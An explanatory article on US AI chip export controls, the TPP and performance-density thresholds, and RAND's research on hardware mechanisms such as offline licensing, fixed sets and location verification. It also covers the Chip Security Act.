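# RAND research on AI chip export controls and hardware mechanisms

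## AI chip export controls and how RAND came to study them

AI chip export controls are US government rules that require companies to get permission before they send the most powerful AI processors to certain countries, above all China. The United States introduced them in October 2022 and has rewritten them several times since. RAND, a nonprofit US policy research organisation, has published on the subject since January 2024. Some of its researchers study whether the controls work and what they cost, while others study whether engineers could build chips that enforce limits on their own use or let outsiders verify such limits.

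### Why governments can control AI chips

Companies train and run AI models on specialised chips in data centres, and the computing power these chips provide is called compute. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) reported that the compute used to train leading systems had grown by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. They argued that compute is a good target for government action because it is feasible to govern. Chips are physical objects that have to cross borders, while data, algorithms and finished models are files that anyone can copy.

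The number of chips needed also helps export controls work, because a handful of smuggled chips will not train a leading model. As of June 2025, Colossus, the computing cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer GB200s, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Nvidia designs all of these, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes their processors. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) notes that extra manufacturing capacity takes years to build. A buyer whom the United States shuts out therefore has few other suppliers and cannot expect new ones soon.

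It is unclear whether the controls achieve their purpose. Smugglers can move chips, and a company can rent compute abroad without importing anything. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI further.

The controls cover data-centre chips, and the official reason for them is military. The Commerce Department reasons that developers train advanced AI on these chips, and that armed forces can then use that AI to improve the design and use of weapons. The military rationale can mislead people into thinking that the controls target the chips inside weapons, but Heim remarked in the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* that the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to the one in a washing machine.

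### What the Bureau of Industry and Security does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology, and gives each entry a classification number. The two entries that recur throughout the debate are 3A090, which covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090, which covers computers, assemblies and components that contain them. US jurisdiction also extends to some goods made abroad with American technology, which matters because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

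Whether a listed chip needs an export licence depends on its destination, and sometimes on the buyer or the intended use. If it needs one, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews the application under a stated policy. That policy may be a presumption of approval, which means the exporter can expect a licence unless something is wrong, or a presumption of denial, which means the exporter can expect a refusal.

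A licence exception lets exporters ship without an individual licence if they meet set conditions. In October 2023, BIS created one for chips called Notified Advanced Computing. It covered the less powerful data-centre chips on the list and powerful consumer chips, such as gaming chips. Exporters to China had to notify BIS and wait for clearance before shipping.

Most of the chip controls have been interim final rules, which are binding while the agency collects comments, unlike ordinary proposed rules, which have no force until the agency has collected comments and issued a final version. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended this practice against companies that wanted more warning, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Because it issues rules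 this quickly, BIS often corrects them afterwards. The 2023 rule responded to 43 public comments on its predecessor, covering 78 topics.

### Total processing performance and the two rules

BIS needed a number that would separate chips for advanced AI from the rest. The one it uses is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. These operations, which multiply two numbers and add a third, make up most of the arithmetic in AI. The industry counts each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Manufacturers' datasheets normally include that doubling already, so one can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input.

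Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from looking more powerful just because it works with shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers often performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 4,800. If the results differ, BIS uses the highest. It excludes the larger figures that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

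The October 2022 rule created 3A090 and 4A090 and restricted sales to China. Its performance limit was effectively the same 4,800, but a chip was controlled only if it also exchanged data with other chips above a certain speed, which arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* gives as 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections, and could keep selling to China. In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed test, and SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars Deciphering Latest Restrictions* explains that this brought both chips under control. The new rule also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to a much longer list of countries, with a presumption of denial for China and of approval for most of the added countries.

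In place of the speed test BIS introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have built a supercomputer from many small chips, each under the TPP limit. For data-centre chips the October 2023 limits were these:

- 3A090.a covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
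- 3A090.b covered chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, shows how close a designer can get to such limits without reaching them. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that the chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 296 trillion at 8 bits. Either way, its TPP is 2,368 (148 × 16, or 296 × 8). At 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, its TPP would have been 2,400 and it would have needed a licence or an exception.

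The H100, Nvidia's leading chip when BIS wrote the rule, is nowhere near the line. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese Market* put it at 6.68 times the speed of the H20. That makes about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the main limit. (The Institute for Progress describes the H100 as almost ten times over the threshold, which is right if one measures from 1,600.)

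Nvidia developed two smaller chips for China, the L20 and L2, in the same effort. The table takes its H100 figures from Wccftech and its figures for the other three chips from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed*.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Result under the October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Controlled: TPP far above 4,800 |
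| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not controlled: TPP under 2,400, density under 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Not controlled: TPP under 2,400, density under 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Not controlled: TPP under 1,600 |

The H20's density is low because it uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 with many more of the processing cores disabled, and BIS counts the whole area whether or not the circuits on it work. Nvidia could therefore meet the density test by using a lot of silicon for a chip with modest performance. These limits are the ones that applied when Nvidia designed the H20. BIS has amended 3A090 since then, including in January and February 2025.

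Researchers who compare whole countries or companies need a unit larger than TPP. Many use the H100-equivalent, which is the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. An H20 has about 0.15 times the TPP of an H100, so a cluster of 10,000 H20s is about 1,500 H100-equivalents.

The H100-equivalent is a convenient but rough unit because it counts arithmetic and leaves out memory. The Institute for Progress notes that memory speed usually limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The H20 kept fast memory, so its rating of 0.15 understates its performance at that work. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and counts as one H100-equivalent, but its larger and faster memory makes it better for running models. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H100 cannot, so their conversion also depends on how many bits each number uses. Two careful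 estimates of the same stock of chips may differ for that reason alone.

### RAND's researchers and their publications

RAND's work on chips began with the October 2023 rule. Over the previous year, BIS had watched a company design products around its limits. The rule set new thresholds, and BIS also asked the public for technical solutions that might allow some controlled chips to be sold safely. A group of RAND researchers published a response in January 2024.

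Gabriel Kulp was that paper's lead author. Lennart Heim, a co-author, had trained as a computer engineer, co-founded the research group Epoch and worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Britain. He went on to lead RAND's compute research and became its best-known voice on export controls. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* lists him on the staff from January 2024 to December 2025, so his later statements and writing are not RAND work. Mauricio Baker led RAND's main paper on how countries might verify an agreement on AI. Tobias Sytsma is an economist.

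RAND publishes several types of documents, and the type affects how much weight a claim deserves. Research reports present the results of full studies and are peer-reviewed and edited. Expert Insights papers, formerly called Perspectives, are shorter and offer an expert's analysis of a current policy question. They are also peer-reviewed, but reviewers are often judging an argument more than new data. RAND releases working papers early, generally before formal editing, so that other specialists can comment on the results. The amount of peer review they receive varies. Commentaries are opinion articles for RAND's website or outside outlets, and they do not go through the review that research reports do.

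RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) sets out general principles that reviewers apply at the start of a project, during it, and to the finished product. This review checks the quality of the work but does not make its conclusions an institutional position, and RAND's authors who write about chips do not all agree. Several of the most widely quoted RAND pieces on chips are working papers or commentaries.

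### Main publications and decisions, 2024 to 2026

- **January 2024:** Kulp, Heim and colleagues published their working paper on licence limits inside chips.
- **2024:** Specialists met at an expert workshop on chip mechanisms.
- **January 2025:** The Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion framework, which sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips, and Heim published an analysis of it. On 16 January BIS added new checks for chip manufacturers and their customers, in the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) later corrected.
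- **3 February 2025:** Konstantin Pilz, a RAND research assistant, and Heim published "What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition", an article that appears on Just Security's *Konstantin F. Pilz* page.
- **April 2025:** The US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- **May 2025:** The Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion framework.
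- **July 2025:** The administration said it would approve H20 sales. Baker, Kulp, Heim and colleagues released their paper on verifying international agreements.
- **December 2025:** President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200 to China. Heim left RAND.
- **January 2026:** BIS moved applications for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also noted growing interest in Congress in restricting remote access, the use of chips abroad through a cloud service.
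- **March 2026:** US prosecutors brought three chip-smuggling cases in a single month, by the count of the newsletter AI Central.
- **April 2026:** The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills. The Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised places, was also moving through Congress.

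## The 2024 proposal to build licence limits into exported chips

On 18 January 2024, seven RAND researchers published a working paper called *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. It discusses two hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs), which are features in or attached to a chip that enforce or verify a limit on where or how people use it. Offline licensing lets a chip run only while it holds a valid licence, and a fixed set lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small group of other chips. Chipmakers had a reason to be interested in HEMs because BIS had suggested three months earlier that it might exempt chips with suitable limits from the export controls.

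### BIS's question and RAND's answer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended its October 2023 rule with seven questions for the public. The second was about developing technical solutions that would exempt items otherwise classified under export control classification numbers 3A090 and 4A090. BIS wanted ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of controlled chips to train large general-purpose models with dangerous capabilities. It asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, and for comments on how long they would take to reach the market, what they would cost and how much demand there would be for the chips.

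BIS also sketched its own design. A manufacturer would sell a product containing up to 256 AI chips with fast connections among them, and would limit traffic between those chips and the outside world to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Customers could still train small and medium-sized models. For comparison, the October 2022 rule set a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second for a single chip.

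The subtitle of RAND's paper repeats the heading of BIS's question almost word for word. Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales, Everett Smith, Lennart Heim, Prateek Puri, Michael Vermeer and Zev Winkelman wrote the 81-page paper, according to the copy of RAND's summary page in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. BIS first asked for comments by 18 December 2023, then extended the deadline to 17 January 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). RAND published the paper the day after the extended deadline. The timing and the subtitle suggest that the team wrote it with BIS's question in mind, but it is unclear whether RAND ever filed it as a comment.

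### How offline licensing works

Ten days before RAND's paper appeared, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed nearly the same mechanism, which it called "operating licenses". CNAS (2024) compared it to the product keys that unlock commercial software, and noted that some companies already sell hardware on these terms. A security module in the chip would need a new key from the manufacturer or a regulator at regular intervals. The issuer could refuse new keys to an owner who had acquired the chip in breach of export controls or refused a legally required check.

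James Petrie took the idea from both papers and worked out the details. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, described the simplest version that might work, using changes to firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. The process has five steps:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identification number, along with any information the regulator wants about the owner, the location or the purpose.
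2. If the regulator approves, it creates a small file that names the chip, carries a licence number and states how much use it allows. The regulator signs this file with a private key. Nobody without the key can produce the signature, but any chip that stores the matching public key can check it.
3. The owner loads the file. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is for this chip and not another, and makes sure that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. It also rejects impossible allowances, such as a negative number.
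4. The chip records the licence as used, adds the allowance to an internal meter and works normally while the meter counts down.
5. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it displays an error message and refuses to compute.

The mechanism is "offline" because the chip never has to contact the regulator. An owner whose data centre has no internet connection could email the identification numbers and load the licences by hand. The regulator can shut the chip down by declining to renew its licence, so it does not need access to the chip.

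Who signs the licences matters a good deal. CNAS was open to manufacturers issuing the keys. Petrie thought manufacturers should not decide who gets a licence, because refusing customers would hurt their business, but they could still distribute licences that a regulator had approved.

Kulp and colleagues had listed several ways to measure use, as had the CNAS report. Petrie chose clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because they track running time closely and every AI chip can count them. The example licence in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second. A chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of a part-used licence, a drawback Petrie credits the RAND paper with identifying.

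Longer licences mean less paperwork, but they also give a smuggler more running time after the regulator has cut the chip off. The chip's memory limits how short licences can be. To stop owners from using the same licence twice, a chip needs memory that they cannot rewrite, and Petrie guessed that existing chips might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of it. If a chip had 60 spare bits, used one for each licence and worked for five years, each licence would have to last at least a month.

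Licences would limit how quickly a company could complete a large training run. For example, a company with licences for 1,000 H100 chips would need about eight years for a run of 10^26 operations if the chips averaged 40% of their theoretical maximum speed. At the full speed of 989 trillion operations per second, one H100 does about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 30 days, so the run would need about 39,000 chip-months of licences, or 13,000 chips for three months. Real clusters run well below full speed. At 40%, the run would take about 97,500 chip-months, and a meter that counted clock cycles would count all of that time against the licences.

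Offline licensing is a good way to limit how much compute an owner has, but it does not detect what the owner does with it. A company with enough valid licences could train any model it liked. The mechanism is therefore poorly suited to preventing large training runs, which BIS had asked about, and better suited to preventing smuggling. The regulator would still have to find out that a chip had moved, because a smuggler could arrange for the original buyer to keep applying for licences. Petrie suggested random inspections, after which the regulator would stop licensing any missing chips. Location verification, which estimates where a chip is from the delay in its replies to a server, might partly replace these inspections.

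### How a fixed set works

The fixed set relies on how developers train large models. They divide the work among thousands of chips, which must combine their results after each small step before starting the next. If the connections between the chips are slow, the chips spend most of their time waiting.

For example, one full update to Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights, is 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. A set of chips that could send only 1 gigabyte per second would take 13.5 minutes to pass that update to another set. If the developer had to do this after every step of a 100,000-step training run, the exchanges alone would take more than two and a half years.

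Chips in the same set communicate at full speed. In BIS's example of how they might identify one another, each chip would hold a private key in a tamperproof part of its silicon and use it to sign messages to the others. A chip from outside the set could not produce a valid signature, so the set's members would exchange data with it only at the slow rate.

Later researchers generally credit the fixed set to Kulp and colleagues, although BIS had already outlined a very similar idea. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adapts it to existing chips by limiting the network between small groups of chips, or "pods". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares the two approaches. Limits on a building's network are quicker to introduce because they need no new chips, but someone has to keep checking that the owner has not rewired the building.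 Limits inside the chip are harder to undo, but the manufacturer has to build them in.

The cap would make the 10^26-operation run take longer than any developer would wait. A fixed set of 256 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 10^17 operations per second and would need about 31 years to complete the run, which 13,000 chips at full speed could finish in three months. However, a set of 256 chips each five times as fast would need only about six years, so a regulator would have to reduce the size of the sets as chips improved or limit the total performance of a set.

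The scheme also has practical problems. A set that can never admit new chips shrinks each time one fails, but if the manufacturer provides a secure way to add replacements, an attacker may find a way to use it to enlarge the set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which Kulp co-authored, lists this problem among the open research questions, more than a year after the RAND paper. The list also includes basic questions, such as how large a set should be, how much outside bandwidth it should have, and whether the chips, the network switches or the cluster's management software should enforce the limit.

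### Security, redesign time and cost

RAND's researchers were cautiously positive about feasibility. They wrote in the abstract that HEMs "have the potential" to help the United States achieve its goals for governing AI. Most of the abstract is about attacks: who might want to defeat the mechanisms, how they might do it, and what protection chipmakers could add.

Petrie repeats the RAND paper's point that designers should worry most about attacks that someone can repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. If a skilled technician could disable the licence check on one chip in a day, 13,000 chips would take 13,000 working days, or about 52 years of one person's labour. A government might pay for that, but a smuggling ring probably would not. Petrie also repeats the paper's point that a chip could guard against tampering with its meter by taking several readings of its own use and comparing them,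 and adds that the chip should throw away its remaining allowance if the readings disagree.

Some attacks could defeat the limits on many chips at once. Anyone who stole the regulator's private key could write valid licences for every chip. Petrie proposed giving keys to several regulators and requiring perhaps two out of three to sign. The manufacturer's key for signing firmware is just as sensitive, because a thief could use it to install a version without the licence check. A single firmware version with an accidental flaw could also do great damage, because owners who had not yet moved to a later version could exploit the flaw indefinitely.

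Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept in firmware would take three months and a sturdier version six months, with deployment possible within a year. The estimate relied on Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which indicates that the chip already verifies its firmware and blocks a return to older versions. Petrie expected a more secure hardware version to take two to four years, a figure taken from CNAS. These estimates come from outside RAND. Petrie also acknowledged that development time is hard to predict without access to chip details that manufacturers keep private.

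The public evidence on cost is limited. In *FLI Response to BIS*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) answered BIS's question for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology. They argued that the cost to chip companies would not be serious, because leading AI chips already contain secure components that store keys. As support, they described a demonstration that the institute built with the company Mithril Security. It let the owner of an AI model lend it to someone else without revealing the weights, measure the borrower's use, and switch the model off remotely.

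That demonstration shows that secure hardware can enforce terms on a user who might not want to obey them. However, it ran on Intel processors, not AI chips, and it protected a finished model rather than restricting training. Chaudhry and Klein also said they had yet to address some attacks on the hardware. The demonstration offers little guidance on what a licence meter or a fixed set for an H100 would cost. Chaudhry and Klein recommended a pilot programme, which seems the right conclusion.

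### Slow links, small models and finished models

The fixed set depends on large training runs needing fast connections among all the chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concludes that fixed sets may lose their effect quickly, citing a 2025 paper by Douillard and colleagues, who obtained comparable performance from models trained with much less bandwidth between groups of chips.

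A cap of 1 gigabyte per second would only modestly slow training methods in which each group of chips trains alone for many steps before sharing its results. For example, 32,000 H100s could be divided into 125 fixed sets of 256, with each training step taking ten seconds. If the sets exchange updates after every 500 steps, they work for 83 minutes and then spend 13.5 minutes sending. The 10^26-operation run would take about three and a half months, compared with three months with no delay. BIS could choose a far lower cap, but someone would have to set it before the chips left the factory, without knowing how training methods would develop. Kulp and his later co-authors ask whether a regulator could adjust the cap remotely after sale without opening a new route for attackers, but they do not answer the question.

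Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number at around ten for some of the best models of the time, and notes that eight H100s are not quite enough for Llama 3 405B at 16 bits per weight. A set of 256 could therefore run more than 20 copies at once. The bandwidth cap would hardly matter, because the text going in and out uses very little. To prevent this, a regulator would have to shrink the sets to a handful of chips. Even that might fail, because Llama 3 405B at 8 bits per weight takes up half the memory and fits on eight H100s.

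Small models are another gap. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, two analysts of chip smuggling, pointed out in a comment on the same BIS rule that many specialised models need only tens to hundreds of chips to train. Their comment, CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), gave image classification, robot navigation and protein sequence prediction as examples. Such models may come to matter for the military and surveillance uses that BIS wants to prevent. BIS had accepted this gap when it chose to leave small and medium-scale training open, but anyone assessing an exemption would have to count it as a drawback.

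Offline licensing does better on all these points. A chip without a licence stops working whether its owner wants to train a large model, train a small one or run one that somebody else trained, and training over slow links does not get around this. The drawback is that a licence permits every use of the chip or none. A regulator who wants to permit hospital research and forbid weapons research on the same type of chip has to rely on applicants to state their purpose truthfully.

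Chaudhry and Klein raised the possibility of combining the two mechanisms. A chip could work freely in a small group and require approval only when it detected that it was part of a cluster above a certain size or connection speed. Most customers would then not have to renew licences. The combination would still be vulnerable to training over slow links, because small clusters joined by such links would never trigger the approval requirement.

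### Chips already sold

A manufacturer cannot build a fixed set of partners into chips it has already sold. For existing chips in data centres, the fixed set therefore amounts to limits on the network, which require inspections.

Offline licensing has a better chance, because Petrie's version is a firmware update. The government could compel owners to install it, or make installation a condition of buying more chips on favourable terms. Manufacturers could refuse to honour the warranty without it. The chip could then produce a signed report proving that the owner had installed the update and could not restore the old firmware.

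These incentives work on companies that want to stay on good terms with Nvidia and the US government. Someone with smuggled H100s has no warranty to lose and does not intend to apply for a licence, and the protection against reverting to older firmware takes effect only after the owner installs the new version. The update would be most useful against the diversion of chips that already had the licence check when they left a lawful data centre for an unlawful one. It would do very little about chips diverted before its release.

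### Whether buyers would accept the limits

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents companies with more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, objected to the whole idea. In its one-paragraph answer to BIS's question, in *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024), the association warned of "yet another chilling effect" on purchases of American chips, because buyers would worry about their privacy and about the US government watching how they used the product. It also doubted that anyone could track semiconductors this way, since the industry ships more than a trillion a year.

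The point about a trillion chips is weak, since BIS had asked only about the small fraction that fall under 3A090 and 4A090. The worry about buyers deserves more attention. The association reported that over 80% of US semiconductor sales are overseas, and that some foreign customers were already avoiding American components the rules did not cover, to protect themselves against future restrictions. The association has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but a feature designed to let the US government turn off a customer's equipment would give such customers a much stronger reason to buy elsewhere.

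In their comment, published five weeks after the association submitted its own, Chaudhry and Klein argued that secure hardware can enforce a rule without a back channel for spying. They have a good case, at least for offline licensing, because the regulator sends the licence to the chip and the chip need not report what it has been computing. Petrie expected owners to prefer this to a system that gave regulators remote access. But foreign buyers also risk depending on a foreign government that can refuse to renew the licence, perhaps during a trade dispute unrelated to AI. Better cryptography does not solve that problem, because the mechanism is meant to give the government the power to refuse.

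Demand would probably depend on what else a buyer could get. In January 2024 a Chinese company could not expect a licence for an H100, so a version with limits might have been attractive. A company in a country where BIS presumed approval could get the same chip without limits and would have had no reason to choose the restricted one. Chaudhry and Klein saw the Chinese buyers as an opportunity, and argued that sales to low-risk customers in China would strengthen American firms. But Chinese buyers also have the most reason to distrust the chip, and some have the resources to attack it.

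### Conditional export licensing and what BIS did

BIS had suggested a form of conditional export licensing, in which the government treats a chip more leniently if it has certain security features. Later advocates used the same name for proposals with different terms. In December 2024 a further report from CNAS (2024) urged the Commerce Department to define a set of features that would protect a chip from new restrictions. This was meant to give companies a commercial reason to pay for research into HEMs, alongside direct government funding.

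rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from 2025, was stricter. It would leave every existing control in place and extend controls to more sales, but only for chips that lacked a security certificate. Fixed sets and offline licensing both appear in it as ways to qualify. The proposal also concedes that some mechanisms may need years of research before manufacturers can build them securely, and it therefore suggests that BIS should phase in the requirement.

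Under the idea BIS raised in 2023, a company could have sold a restricted H100 to a customer who could not otherwise buy one. Under the later proposals, a company that added the features would keep a market it already had. These proposals depend less on the mechanism being hard to defeat. If somebody defeats it in a country that could buy the chips anyway, the United States is roughly where it started, whereas a failure under the 2023 idea would give controlled chips to the buyers BIS wanted to stop.

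The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) appears never to have granted the exemption. The CNAS report of December 2024 and the 2025 proposal both describe conditional licensing as something the Commerce Department had yet to create. In January 2025, BIS expanded its controls on the most powerful chips through the AI diffusion framework. A year later, BIS (2026) made some advanced chips eligible for export to China through case-by-case review, but it selected those chips by their processing performance and memory speed.

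Most of the conditions attached to that route are duties for sellers and buyers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, they cap total shipments to China at half the volume of equivalent US sales and require exporters to identify users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access. The institute doubts that anyone can verify compliance inside China, where a buyer can move chips after import or hide behind a shell company. Offline licensing was proposed for that situation, since a regulator that found out a buyer had moved a chip could refuse its next licence, and the chip would stop working.

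## The expert workshop on chip mechanisms and the push for location verification

In 2024 RAND also presented hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) to a workshop of specialists. Congress has since focused on location verification, which is less drastic than offline licensing or the fixed set because it does not limit what a chip can do. By early December 2026, a bill that could require location verification for exported AI chips was close to passing, and Nvidia had announced that some customers would have to use its own version.

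### The 2024 workshop

The participants came from industry, civil society and government. Gabriel Kulp, Lennart Heim and their co-author Siu published an account of the discussion, *Insights from a Workshop on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, on 12 June 2025. The group considered whether engineers could make each mechanism work and whether companies and governments would accept it. The two answers can be very different. An audit of a data centre, for example, needs no new technology, but someone has to give the auditors access.

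The participants judged that the hard part would be protecting the mechanisms against a well-resourced state. A chip's owner can open the package in a laboratory and study the circuits under a microscope. Technicians can measure the chip's power use while it handles a secret key, or disturb its voltage as it checks a licence. Unlike most smugglers, a state can afford to destroy hundreds of chips while it looks for a flaw. It can also recruit one of the manufacturer's engineers instead of attacking the chip directly.

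The security a mechanism needs therefore depends on who is trying to defeat it. A fairly modest check may be enough for a cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but it would achieve little on a chip already in a Chinese government laboratory.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* came out of a different workshop, in August 2024. It treats location as one of several facts that a chip might report, along with training compute and cluster configuration. Location is the simplest of these to check because doing so does not involve looking at the customer's work.

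### How a reply time limits a chip's distance

To estimate where a chip is, a server sends it a signal, the chip answers, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal has to go out and come back. Light covers about 300,000 km in a second, or 1,500 km in 5 milliseconds, so a chip that replies after 5 milliseconds is at most 750 km away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 500 km. A cautious regulator would use the 750 km limit, because a cheating owner could send the signal part of the way by radio, which moves through air at almost the speed of light.

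The chip will usually be much closer than the limit, because cables do not run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to compute its answer. If these delays took up 3 of the 5 milliseconds, the chip would be within 200 km by fibre. But the server cannot safely subtract the 3 milliseconds, because the owner may have found a way to shorten the delays. Each millisecond that the server cannot account for adds 150 km to the radius.

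An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is inside the circle. A slow reply gives very little information about the chip's location, since it might be in China or in the right building with a congested connection.

Export controls often need only this kind of rough answer. Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore, and the server is in Singapore. The island of Hainan, at China's southern end, is more than 1,800 km away. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take at least 12 milliseconds to get there and back, so a faster reply rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. Ruling out China would be much harder from Hanoi, which is roughly 130 km from the Chinese border. The reply would have to reach a server there in less than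 0.9 milliseconds, and the chip might take longer than that just to compute it.

Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside all of their circles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, estimates the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to show that a chip had moved from an approved data centre to a warehouse across town, which may be the first stage of a smuggling route.

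### Why the chip needs a key and the server needs guarding

Timing alone cannot show which device replied, so an owner who had sold the chips could leave an ordinary computer in the data centre to answer for them. To prevent this, each chip holds a private key that the owner cannot read. The server sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks both the signature and the response time. The number must be new each time, or the owner could record an answer and replay it.

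The chip's owner cannot fool this check by forwarding the signal. If a computer in Johor passed the random number to a chip in Shenzhen and sent back the signed answer, the trip to Shenzhen and back would add to the delay. Software that disguises an internet address does not help either, because the calculation does not use the address. Satellite positioning is easier to fool, since a transmitter near the chip can imitate the satellites.

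Someone could defeat location verification by extracting the key from a chip, putting it in a small device in Johor, and shipping the chip to China. The server would still receive correct, fast replies. The workshop's concern about states applies here, because a smuggler would struggle to extract a separate key from each of thousands of chips, but a government might find a quick method or obtain the keys from the factory.

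The regulator also has to know where the servers are and trust whoever runs them. The measurement gives a distance from the server, so anyone who secretly moved a server would move the circle with it. Anyone who controlled the server's clock could report a shorter time. A server inside China would be under Chinese jurisdiction, so trusted servers would have to be in neighbouring countries and on the routes that smugglers use.

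Even a perfect location check cannot show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Malaysian data centre through a cloud service, the chips will still be where the seller declared them. A failed check also does not stop the chip from working. A smuggler can disconnect it, and the regulator will learn only that it has stopped responding. The regulator can then investigate the buyer and block its next order, so location verification is mainly a way to catch middlemen who expect to order again.

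### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, co-leads the bill, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads the Senate version. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that agencies explore location verification for advanced AI chips to ensure they are not in countries of concern. The bill's supporters have cited the plan to show that they are carrying out the president's policy. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, Huizenga says that the bill supports the plan's recommendations and that its sponsors received technical help from the administration and comments from industry.

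The bill's central requirement has become looser. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) posted in late August 2025 would have given the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism "that permits location verification" on each covered chip before export. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 keeps the one-year deadline but has a broader requirement. According to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. This requirement applies "to the maximum extent practicable", and the department is limited to techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

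Several methods would satisfy that definition. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July 2025, already listed these:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certificates from a company with its headquarters in the United States, if that company keeps secure and continuous control of the chips
- location checks that use signals from a trusted "landmark" server
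- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce chooses

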